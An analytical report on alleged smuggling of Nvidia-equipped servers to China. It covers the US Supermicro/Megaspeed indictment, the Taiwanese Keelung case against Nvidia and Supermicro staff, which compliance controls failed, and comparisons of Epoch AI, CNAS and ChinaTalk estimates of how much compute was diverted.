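On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the original and adds a fourth person to the case, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao conspired with Liaw, Chang and others to divert servers, partly on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that Nvidia had already stopped supplying.

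Shao allegedly paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the orders were for. One of those companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), an AFP report in The Korea Times. Prosecutors say the customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military.

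Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) adds detail about how the defendants allegedly got around Supermicro's decision to stop dealing with Megaspeed. The article is AI-assisted and draws on the Justice Department and the Associated Press. Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in about late February 2025. According to prosecutors, Sun told Liaw that these compliance checks had kept Megaspeed from becoming a customer. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

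These 1,000 servers should not be added to the $2.5 billion, because a request for an order does not show that they were delivered. Megaspeed also appears to be a different company from Company-1, because in spring 2025 Company-1 was buying hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers from Supermicro while Megaspeed was on hold.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025. The next month, according to the indictment, Liaw told Shao that Supermicro was starting to take orders for Nvidia-equipped servers and urged him to "quickly order 256". Liaw also allegedly sent Shao a screenshot of an October 2025 *New York Times* article about Megaspeed's former chief executive and suspected sales of banned chips to China, and Shao replied with a sobbing emoji. If the messages are genuine, Liaw was still in touch with Shao after both Supermicro and Nvidia had acted against Megaspeed.

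The indictment seems to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Megaspeed, which is not a defendant, has said that its business is lawful and that it is conducting an internal inquiry.

Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Jensen Huang either. Jensen Huang told senators in December that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips. The indictment does not name Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive in the *Times* article, and prosecutors have not accused her of wrongdoing.

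The matter involved at least a serious conflict of interest. It could have required Nvidia's compliance staff to judge a customer with a personal connection to their chief executive, though they blacklisted Megaspeed anyway.

### The defence and the trial

The four people whom prosecutors have charged are in very different positions:

| Person | Alleged role | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
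| Liaw | Directed orders and pressed for their approval | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
| Chang | Directed orders and interfered with audits | At large |
| Sun | Brokered orders and staged dummy servers | Pleaded guilty to four counts |
| Shao | Financed purchases and arranged shipments | At large, believed to be in China |

Liaw is therefore the only one likely to stand trial soon. A court released him on bail after his arrest, according to a CNN report carried by KION. Patel reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defence. The new indictment could delay the trial again. Taiwanese prosecutors are pursuing a separate case over servers with Nvidia's B300 chips.

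Little of Liaw's defence is public beyond the denial. The trial will probably depend largely on what he knew. Sales executives often press compliance staff to release a large order, and thanking a customer for "bringing big business", as Liaw allegedly did with Shao in April 2025, is not a crime. The alleged text about Megaspeed is more damaging, because it suggests he knew the name on the order would be false.

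But Megaspeed is in Singapore, so a defendant could have known that it was the real buyer without knowing that the servers would go to China. To prove knowledge of the destination, prosecutors can point to other messages in which the defendants, Company-1's executives and the brokers allegedly discussed where in China to send the servers. The jury will have to decide what those messages mean and which of them Liaw saw.

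### Which controls failed and which worked

If the allegations are true, the end-user records failed completely. Senior staff allegedly helped write the customer's description of itself, so the compliance team would have learned very little by comparing it with what those staff said.

Compliance staff noticed a problem and stopped shipments to Company-1, but the holds later failed because people who wanted the sale could pressure the staff who had imposed them. Supermicro could require someone outside the sales organisation to approve lifting any hold. However, Liaw sat on the board, so an ordinary manager would have been in a weak position to refuse him. The approval would have had to come from someone he could not influence, such as an independent director or an outside firm.

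The hold on Megaspeed seems to have been more effective. According to the alleged messages, Megaspeed could not buy in its own name, so Liaw had to look for another company to place the order. That would have taken time and involved more people who could later give evidence. But a hold on one company doesn't help much if nobody asks why the next customer wants the same goods. More than 1,000 servers with eight H100s each would draw over 10 megawatts, the level at which BIS now recommends extra scrutiny of a data centre. Checking whether the Japanese company had a data centre with that much power might have stopped the order.

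Supermicro's audit is the most worrying failure, because visiting the customer is normally one of the better ways to discover a diversion. The people under suspicion allegedly influenced who carried out the audit and what the auditors saw. When Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia's staff look inside boxes, Nvidia stopped selling to it without first proving where the servers had gone. Stopping sales when a customer refuses an inspection takes little effort and doesn't require the inspector to recognize a convincing replica.

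The government inspection may also have been more useful than the dummies suggest. A camera recorded Sun preparing for it, and speaking to the officer exposed him to an accusation of lying to a federal official. But prosecutors did not say in their March announcements what first alerted them to the scheme, so the inspection may have added evidence to an investigation already under way.

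## The Taiwanese case against Nvidia and Supermicro staff

The case in Taiwan concerns only 130 servers, but The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) calls it the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over AI chip smuggling. On 24 August 2026, the District Prosecutors' Office in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, indicted a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Supermicro's, and several people at companies that bought, stored or exported the servers.

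Prosecutors say the defendants obtained the servers, which contained Nvidia's B300 chips, by pretending that a Taiwanese company would use them in Taiwan. Seventy-four of the servers then went to China. No court has ruled on the charges, and most of the public detail comes from the prosecutors' statement.

### Eight defendants or nine

Some reports give eight defendants and others nine, depending on whether they include a related case. Prosecutors charged eight people over the server sales and a ninth over the alleged siphoning of money from a distributor, as Taipei Times (2026) explains. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), from the English service of Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA), identifies them by surname and job:

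| Defendant | Job | Charged over |
|---|---|---|
| Chang | Distribution manager, Nvidia Taiwan | Server sales |
| Lin | Sales manager, Supermicro Taiwan | Server sales and the distributor's money |
| Wang | Sales manager, Supermicro Taiwan | Server sales |
| Lu | Chief executive of Albatron, the distributor | Server sales and the distributor's money |
| Chen | President of Flying Tiger, the buyer | Server sales |
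| Tsai | Project manager at Chief Telecom, a data-centre company | Server sales |
| Yu | Head of Chance See, a customs-clearance company | Server sales |
| Wang | Head of Long Wins, a trading company | Server sales |
| Ho | Head of Quintai Electronics | The distributor's money only |

Another man surnamed Chen, whom prosecutors describe as the person in charge of Flying Tiger, is on the run. They had not indicted him by the time of the announcement. Nvidia's Chang is not Steven Chang, the Supermicro manager who is a fugitive in the American case.

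The investigation apparently grew by accident out of a coast guard drugs case, according to the Taiwanese television network SETN's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億*. In May prosecutors asked a court to detain three people, in what Taipei Times' *Prosecutors seek to detain trio over AI chip smuggling* (2026) called Taiwan's first crackdown on semiconductor smuggling. On 29 June prosecutors searched Supermicro's Taiwan headquarters, Albatron and Chief Telecom, according to 王 (2026), in *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人*. They reached Nvidia's Chang only in a third round of searches in July. By then seven people were in detention, according to CNA's *輝達晶片伺服器銷中案第3波搜索 輝達經理遭收押* (2026).

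### The approved-buyer list

Nvidia and Supermicro restrict who can buy B300 servers. Prosecutors say a buyer must be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, must give both companies documents about the end user and the intended use, and may not resell the servers. For larger orders, sales and technical staff from both companies must also inspect the site. English reports give the threshold as "eight or more" or "more than eight" servers, and an order for 130 needed an inspection under either. The Chinese phrase in *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026) normally includes the number, so "eight or more" is probably right.

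Nvidia controlled the list, and prosecutors have not disclosed how Flying Tiger got onto it. The Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that some defendants allegedly created fake websites and falsified information, which might have helped, but no one has publicly alleged that anyone at Nvidia put Flying Tiger on the list improperly. In February 2025, the people behind the company had also allegedly taken control of a firm in Japan to use as a stopping point for exports. They allegedly planned the exports that July, once they had a buyer.

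Flying Tiger then declared that it would use the 130 servers itself, in rented space at a Taiwanese data centre. That alone should have raised questions, because Flying Tiger was a server trading company, and such companies do not usually need 130 of the most powerful servers for their own work. BIS had listed a mismatch between a customer's business and its order as a warning sign two months before the alleged plan took shape.

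Albatron, a listed company that distributes Supermicro's products, placed the order on Flying Tiger's behalf. This limited Supermicro's view of the real buyer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, which draws on the trade newspaper Digitimes. A distributor should be an extra safeguard, because it deals with the customer directly and can see who is paying, but prosecutors accuse Albatron's chief executive, Lu, of finding a Chinese buyer for some of the servers. They also say that Flying Tiger couldn't afford the order and that Chinese companies supplied the payment. If so, the source of the money was probably the clearest clue to the real buyer, and Nvidia's Chang allegedly hid it.

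### An inspection of the wrong thing

The site inspection was the strictest of the controls. Flying Tiger declared its location as a data centre run by Chief Telecom, which rents out space for other companies' servers. Prosecutors say the defendants knew the data centre did not have enough electricity or bandwidth available for 130 of these machines.

The inspection did take place, according to The Next Web. Chang and one of the two Supermicro managers allegedly took "unsuspecting" colleagues to the data centre and concealed that Flying Tiger had never leased enough room for the order. Chang then emailed his superiors at Nvidia to say the checks were complete and ask for approval. Nvidia approved the order, and Supermicro agreed to the sale.

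The colleagues would have seen a real data centre with racks, power supplies and cooling. They needed to know how much of it Flying Tiger had rented, which is hard to tell by walking around. Even 130 H100 servers would need about 1.3 megawatts, and B300 servers need more. A technician could have calculated the power needed in advance and asked Chief Telecom whether Flying Tiger's contract covered it.

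However, the answer might have come from someone involved in the scheme. Tsai, the Chief Telecom project manager, is among the eight defendants, and SETN reports that the group used a fictitious lease to pass the review. As with the allegedly false leases in the American case, the inspectors needed independent confirmation. Chief Telecom's billing department, for instance, should have known how much power Flying Tiger was paying for.

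The threshold in the companies' own rule was sensible. It covered a data centre just big enough for Flying Tiger's order, even though such a site would have fallen far below BIS's 10-megawatt threshold for extra scrutiny. The rule failed because of the people who carried out the inspection.

### Three deliveries

Supermicro delivered the servers in three stages, which gave it two more chances to notice that something was wrong.

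The first deal was for two servers. When the original buyer could not pay, Lu allegedly referred Flying Tiger to a buyer in China. The next delivery was of 64 servers. Before it took place, the head of the trading company Long Wins heard about the deal from Supermicro's Wang and allegedly put Lu in touch with another Chinese buyer. The two Chens gave Supermicro's Taiwan branch a false statement to get the servers released.

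Prosecutors say Supermicro's Wang was not part of the original plan. He allegedly told his colleague Lin that he had found out where the servers were going, and Lin agreed to give him a share of the proceeds to avoid exposure. An employee who discovers a fraud might normally report it, but Wang apparently put the money ahead of his duty to his employer, which is easier to understand given how much 64 B300 servers could bring in.

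Of these 66 servers, 50 went to China through Indonesia and 16 went directly. Another 64 followed in the last stage. Eight of them travelled to Japan and then Hong Kong before reaching buyers on the mainland. Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities in the papers or shipments of the other 56, which were supposed to go to a company in Japan, and stopped them. That accounts for all 130:

| Delivery | Servers | What happened to them |
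|---|---|---|
| Initial | 2 | China, as part of the same three batches as the next 64 |
| Main | 64 | China; with the initial two, 50 through Indonesia and 16 directly |
| Final | 64 | 8 to China through Japan and Hong Kong; 56 stopped in Taiwan |

Staged delivery could have been a useful control. Before releasing 64 servers, Supermicro could have asked to see the first two running in the data centre. Before releasing the final 64, it could have asked to see the previous 66, which should have been easy to find. Remote readings from the machines, or a visit by an engineer from another office, would have been enough. Supermicro seems instead to have relied on a new statement from the same customer.

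Yu's company handled customs clearance, another point where somebody might have questioned the goods. Prosecutors accuse the company's head of taking part, so having the exporter's agent at this step offered little protection. The customs officers who stopped the last shipment did not work for any of the companies involved and had no share in the sale.

### What Chang could supply

Better locks or stock counts would not have stopped the scheme because, as in other diverted sales, Supermicro had agreed to sell the servers, so its records could have balanced.

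The buyers had customers in China, access to money, a distributor and routes out of Taiwan, but Supermicro would not sell to them without Nvidia's approval. Chang allegedly got them that approval by reporting that an inspection had been successful. The prosecutors' statement calls him the "key figure" in "authorizing the release of the B300 GPUs", according to the Associated Press. His approval therefore worked rather like a release note for the entire order, but it was given before any of the goods were in a warehouse.

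This makes the Keelung case the clearest public example of an insider providing an approval rather than access to goods. The American indictment also alleges pressure on compliance staff, but those defendants allegedly also had to stage dummy servers and manage audits long after the sale. In Taiwan, the alleged deception of Nvidia consisted largely of one visit and one email.

As prosecutors describe it, the scheme needed people at the distributor, the data centre and the customs agent as well as Chang, and even so, customs officers stopped 43 percent of the servers. An approval lets goods leave the seller correctly labelled as sold, but someone still has to get them across a border.

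The other approvers seem to have added little protection. Two companies and a distributor all formally had a say, but Chang's superiors relied on Chang, and Supermicro relied partly on Nvidia. Chang's job was to manage Nvidia's sales partners, so he would have been a poor choice to certify one of their customers even if he had been honest. If a technician who attended the inspection had sent Nvidia's compliance department a separate report stating the customer's contracted power, Chang would have had to persuade the technician too.

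### Charges under Taiwanese law

Breaking American export controls is not in itself a crime in Taiwan, so the Keelung prosecutors charged the eight with breach of trust and forging documents. Taiwan has its own export controls and has tightened them in recent years, but the reported charges are not based on them.

Breach of trust is an offence against the person or company whose affairs someone is supposed to manage. In an unrelated case, 臺灣士林地方法院's *刑事判決 114年度易字第90號*, a Taipei court applied the offence to a company's chief technology officer and sentenced him to a year in prison. The court said he had a duty to do his work faithfully and not to sacrifice his employer's interests for private gain.

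This could plausibly apply to Chang, Lin and Supermicro's Wang, who worked for the companies they allegedly deceived. The data-centre manager, the customs agent and the traders did not work for them, so prosecutors presumably regard them as accomplices. The forgery charge more directly covers the false paperwork, including the end-user documents stating that the servers would stay in Taiwan.

Under the breach of trust charges, Nvidia and Supermicro are the victims, although both companies were paid for the servers and probably made their usual profit. The defence could argue that an employee who brings in a large, fully paid order has not harmed his employer. Prosecutors say the scheme raised the companies' compliance costs, and a supplier that loses control of restricted chips also risks penalties in the United States. But the charges are not really about China getting the chips, which is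 the main harm that export controls are meant to prevent.

The penalties are also lower. Prosecutors want the five-year maximum for Chang and three others, while the export charge in the American Supermicro case carries up to 20 years. The difference could matter to someone weighing a large payment against the risk, though people who commit fraud generally don't expect to be caught.

The charges over Albatron's money fall under a different law, the Securities and Exchange Act, because Albatron is a listed company. Ho, a friend of Lin's, allegedly gave Lu four false invoices to hide the flow of illicit proceeds, and about NT$39 million (roughly $1.2 million) left Albatron as a result. Focus Taiwan calls the offence aggravated breach of trust, while The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026) calls it embezzlement. Albatron is the most obvious corporate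 victim in the case, because its shareholders lost money whatever happened to the servers.

### The profit

Prosecutors put the illicit gain at $21,205,531, or about NT$675 million, and say it went to the Chen who is still at large. That is about $287,000 for each of the 74 servers.

Flying Tiger's alleged profit looks believable given the market price. The Next Web has reported that B300 servers sell in China for around $1 million each, close to double the American price, so the difference is a little under $500,000 a server. The alleged profit would be around 60 percent of that. The rest may have gone to the brokers, the freight companies and the insiders, or the Chinese buyers may have paid less than the market price.

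Press accounts of the indictment give no figure for what Chang received, and the published facts are compatible with either a large payment or little or none. A large payment would fit the simple explanation that insiders divert chips because the price difference leaves plenty of money to share. If he received little or nothing, he may have wanted credit for a big sale, or he may have been less involved than prosecutors believe.

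### The companies' replies and Nvidia's new checks

Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations quickly. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia itself, and in their statement they described the internal controls at Nvidia and Supermicro as "rigorous". That seems generous given what allegedly happened, because strict rules can still depend too much on one manager's word.

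Supermicro said its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of two of its former employees. Its help may well have mattered once investigators reached the company, but they had already detained suspects in May and searched its offices in June. The investigation also reportedly began with a drugs case, which suggests that Supermicro did not uncover the scheme. Days before the indictment, the company disclosed that it had dismissed several employees after an internal investigation into smuggling in the American case.

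Nvidia started changing its checks before the indictment. In mid-July, Wang (2026) reported in *Nvidia cuts list of approved Asian chip buyers by more than half*, citing three unnamed people, that Nvidia had drawn up a new internal list and removed more than half of the Asian customers it had previously authorised. Morales (2026) reports in *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* that, after pressure from Washington, Nvidia also sent inspectors into the field and telephoned customers to check whether their businesses were genuine. Constantin (2026) adds in *Nvidia builds a white list* that vetting became tougher in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan.

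All this came after the June searches in Taiwan, and Chen had already linked tighter checks to the Supermicro investigations. But the effect of the Keelung case is hard to separate from the effects of the American case and political pressure.

A shorter customer list should help, since Nvidia can check a hundred customers more thoroughly than two hundred. But an employee could still vouch for a bad customer on the list. The field inspectors could deal with that problem if they do not report to the sales staff whose orders they inspect. Nvidia has not said publicly who the inspectors report to.

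In November, Nvidia went further in Southeast Asia by requiring cloud providers to join a monitoring programme if they want to be official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Monitoring after delivery would have suited the Flying Tiger order better, because the 66 servers were supposed to be running in a Taiwanese data centre but were not.

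The same month, Nvidia reportedly stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries while it worked out how to comply with the new American licensing rules (TechSpot, *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia*). The halt would probably not have prevented the scheme, even though 50 of the 74 servers passed through Indonesia, because Supermicro thought it was selling to a customer in Taiwan. The servers allegedly went to Indonesia only after Flying Tiger had them.

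### The case since August

No hearing or verdict appears to have been made public by early December. Lu and Ho have admitted their offences and helped investigators, and prosecutors have asked the court to treat them leniently. The reported confessions may cover only the Albatron money. If Lu has also admitted his part in the server sales, he could be a valuable witness, because he dealt with the buyer, the Chinese customers and at least one of the Supermicro managers.

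Chang seems to be disputing the allegations. Prosecutors complain that he played down details of the order and tried to shift the blame, and they cite his attitude as a reason for the maximum sentence. His account is not public. He might say that Flying Tiger or his Supermicro counterpart deceived him about the lease, in which case his email to Nvidia would have been wrong but not dishonest. The main question at trial would then be whether he knew how much space and power Flying Tiger really had.

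The investigation may also widen. In September SETN's *輝達、美超微台灣高層涉盜賣高階伺服器 中國背後主導3藏鏡人現形* named two Chinese companies as the alleged buyers and said investigators were looking for more accomplices and any involvement by Chinese officials. In November SETN's *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員* relayed foreign reports that Nvidia had privately asked Taiwanese officials for help. The Keelung prosecutors said they knew nothing about it.

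Nvidia is examining whether some shipments of controlled products involving Taiwan complied with American rules, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Reviews Shipments Involving Taiwan as Server Makers Report Operations*. The review may or may not include Flying Tiger's servers. If Nvidia finds that a manager approved other orders based on a similar inspection, the 130 servers in Keelung will look less like an isolated failure.

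## Estimates of how many chips are diverted and how many through insiders

Most diversion probably never leads to a prosecution, so the American and Taiwanese cases give little idea of the size of the trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), the latest estimate, puts the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

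An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured by Epoch AI in 8-bit operations per second. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and the older A100 as about a third of one. The central estimate would be roughly a third of the AI computing power in China and 3 percent of the world's.

These figures cover chips that physically entered China, with or without help from insiders, but not chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates those at about a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI did not estimate how much of the smuggling involved insiders, but its list of cases allows a rough estimate.

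### The count of alleged diversions

Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways and combined the results. The first estimate starts from twelve cases in indictments and news reports, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It excludes attempts known to have failed.

Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of the total. Epoch AI estimated that the servers Company-1 bought from Supermicro held about 80,000 chips and assumed that half were B200s, which gives about 141,000 H100-equivalents.

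The Megaspeed entry is the difference between two counts. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI lists the other 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents because most seem to be Blackwells. The missing chips could be in China, but they could also be in storage or at sites that nobody inspected.

Epoch AI therefore adjusts the 282,000 figure. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of the Supermicro servers were diverted to China, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, assuming a median accuracy of 80 percent.

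### How much the detection rate matters

The next step is to allow for undetected smuggling. If public allegations cover a quarter of the trade, the true total is four times the alleged total.

Epoch AI's median guess is that about 25 percent of diversion has come to light. It based this partly on the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It argues that the rate should be higher than in some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals, even if nobody stopped the goods at the time. That seems reasonable for a company that kept invoices and chat messages, but less so for a broker who deals in cash.

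The main text gives a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent for the detection rate, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. The table shows what four rates would imply. The middle column divides 282,000 by the rate. The last column divides about 153,000 by the rate, after a rough version of Epoch AI's discounts that takes the midpoints of its ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed and then 80 percent of the total.

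| Share detected | Implied total, allegations at face value | Implied total, after rough discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 612,000 |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate for this half of the work is about 530,000, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the total. The last column comes close to that result using only midpoints and the detection rate, so the detection rate probably accounts for most of the interval's width.

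The discrepancy between the text and the footnote mainly affects the low end of the range. An upper limit of 60 percent instead of 80 would raise the smallest plausible total by a third but barely change the middle of the range.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for AI chips, and measuring it seems to require already knowing the total. The 25 percent figure is an educated guess, and a rate of 15 percent would make the estimate substantially higher.

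### The count of resale in China

Epoch AI's second estimate starts from sales within China. Selling these chips is legal there, so vendors advertise and reporters can find them. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The next month the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. One vendor said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

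Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, it uses 38 to 150 vendors and mostly 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. The middle of those ranges on a logarithmic scale is about 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each, or roughly 118,000 chips. Some buyers import chips without a vendor, and Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of chips pass through the visible market. Dividing 118,000 by that share gives a total of about 144,000 chips.

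For 2025, Epoch AI uses a wider range of 20 to 200 vendors because reporters published fewer counts. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the United States had blocked the H20. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of chips reached China in those months, and that one seller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million.

Vendors' sales probably rise and fall together to some extent, since they face the same shortages and the same police. Drawing each vendor's sales independently in the simulation would make the interval too narrow, because the highs and lows would mostly cancel out, while drawing one average for all vendors would make it too wide. Epoch AI therefore has all vendors share some of the variation, and gets a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

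The final estimate of 660,000 comes from averaging the simulated totals from the two sides, with more weight on the diversion estimate. Despite this weighting, the result is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and averaging them pulls the median up.

Averaging also narrows the interval, which is harder to justify because the two estimates rely partly on the same evidence. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the servers the *Financial Times* reported on may include some of those in the Supermicro indictment. If the two estimates share errors, the real uncertainty is wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

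Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000. Its own simulation supports slightly less confidence, giving about a 5 percent chance that the total is below 290,000.

### Comparison with CNAS and ChinaTalk

The resale method comes largely from Grunewald and Fist's 2025 CNAS paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. They estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90 percent interval from under 20,000 to nearly 800,000.

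Grunewald and Fist modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small quantities from resellers outside China and send them on. In the other, between one and ten real cloud companies act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. They gave a 75 percent chance that only the first route mattered in 2024, a 20 percent chance that both did, and a 5 percent chance that their whole framework was wrong. Given the later allegations about Company-1 and Megaspeed, they may have given large buyers too little weight, at least for 2025.

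They also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for cards, which implies nearly 100,000 chips in all. Some listings were probably fake, and several sellers may have been advertising the same stock.

ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025, which gave a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. The same simulation had given 240,000 before the Supermicro indictment, which raised the estimate by 30 percent. Epoch AI dates the ChinaTalk estimate to April 2025, but it must be from 2026, because the Supermicro charges became public in March 2026.

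| Median estimate | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips. For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate is 30 percent higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips but 54 percent higher in H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI assumes that about half the smuggled chips were Blackwells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83 percent of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67 percent in the CNAS estimate, and that fewer were A100s.

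ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 is slightly too high on its own assumptions. It treats the 140,000 chips from 2024 as 140,000 H100-equivalents, although CNAS had assumed that many were weaker A100s. Correcting this would bring the total down to about 415,000. Its interval, roughly 194,000 to 1.3 million, is what one gets by adding the low ends for the two years and then the high ends. That makes it too wide unless both years were extreme in the same direction. (Epoch AI's two years don't add up to its total either, but only because the medians of skewed distributions generally don't.)

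All three estimates fall within one another's ranges, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI used the CNAS vendor model, and both later estimates rely on the Supermicro allegations. The three would probably agree fairly well even if the shared assumptions were wrong.

Customs data offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted of servers like Supermicro's, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents on this one route. Two countries' trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for deciding where goods come from, but the gap still makes the lowest estimates harder to believe.

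At the low end, C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched open records for individual shipments and found 50, worth $13.4 million, that were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume. A search for Nvidia chips misses servers that smugglers label as something else, so this kind of count gives a very low minimum.

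### Sorting the cases by insider role

The table divides Epoch AI's twelve cases by whether prosecutors have accused someone at the chip maker or the seller. The entries add up to slightly less than 282,000 because of rounding.

| Cases | H100-equivalents | Share | Insider at the maker or seller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 141,000 | 50% | Yes, two employees charged |
| Megaspeed | 111,000 | 39% | Nobody charged over the missing chips |
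| Outside buyers: Aperia, Li Ming, Hao Global, ALX Solutions, Janford Realtor | 19,000 | 7% | None alleged |
| Brokers and small sellers whom journalists described | 9,000 | 3% | Mostly unknown |

So half of the alleged diversion involves an insider, but that share depends on counting everything Company-1 bought, not just the $510 million of servers that the U.S. Department of Justice alleges went to China. The indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, says that "most of the servers" Company-1 ordered for the defendants were diverted. Counting exactly half of those servers would reduce the insider share to about a third. Counting only the $510 million would reduce the Supermicro case to about 29,000 H100-equivalents, or 17 percent of a smaller total.

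Counting Megaspeed's missing chips as diverted lowers the insider share. If those chips never went to China and all of Company-1's servers did, the insider share would be 82 percent. Supermicro's Liaw is alleged to have helped Megaspeed order servers through another company, which makes it harder to classify Megaspeed's chips as insider or non-insider diversion. But according to the reporting that Epoch AI relies on, Megaspeed's suppliers were Nvidia and another server company, Aivres, so those orders probably do not explain the missing 50,000 chips.

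The Keelung case came too late to be included in any of these estimates. The 74 servers that reached China held about 600 chips, at eight chips per server. Including them would barely change the total, but it would add a second case involving insiders.

The last row of the table may also include insiders. Grunewald and Fist mention a smuggler who claimed to get thousands of chips from companies such as Dell and Supermicro through "strong personal relationships" with their sales representatives. The representatives could have known where the chips were going, or they could equally have just liked a customer who placed large orders. Smugglers also have reason to exaggerate their connections.

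Multiplying any of these shares by 660,000 would be a mistake, because insider schemes may be easier or harder to detect than others. They may be easier because they tend to be large and to puzzle colleagues, or harder because an insider can influence an audit. If investigators detected 40 percent of insider diversion and 20 percent of the rest, and the detected amounts were equal, insiders would account for a third of the true total. If the two rates were reversed, insiders would account for two-thirds.

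### What outside buyers managed without an insider

The cases built on outside buyers give some idea of how much difference an insider makes.

**Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper.** Alan Hao Hsu, the Texas businessman who pleaded guilty with his company in October 2025, bought chips from the computer maker Lenovo. The Wire China reports that he agreed to buy more than 7,000. He told Lenovo's compliance team that the first batch, 60 boards of H100s, was for an American user, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen. For a later order, he named an AI company in Thailand.

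Lenovo says that Hsu falsified his identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court documents indicates that the company took part. The first deal needed no insider because it looked like a domestic sale, which requires no export licence. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* that others in the network obtained chips through straw buyers, replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand and described the goods as generic computer parts. The two men charged over that part of the scheme have pleaded not guilty. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips as having reached China, about a quarter of the number Hsu agreed to buy.

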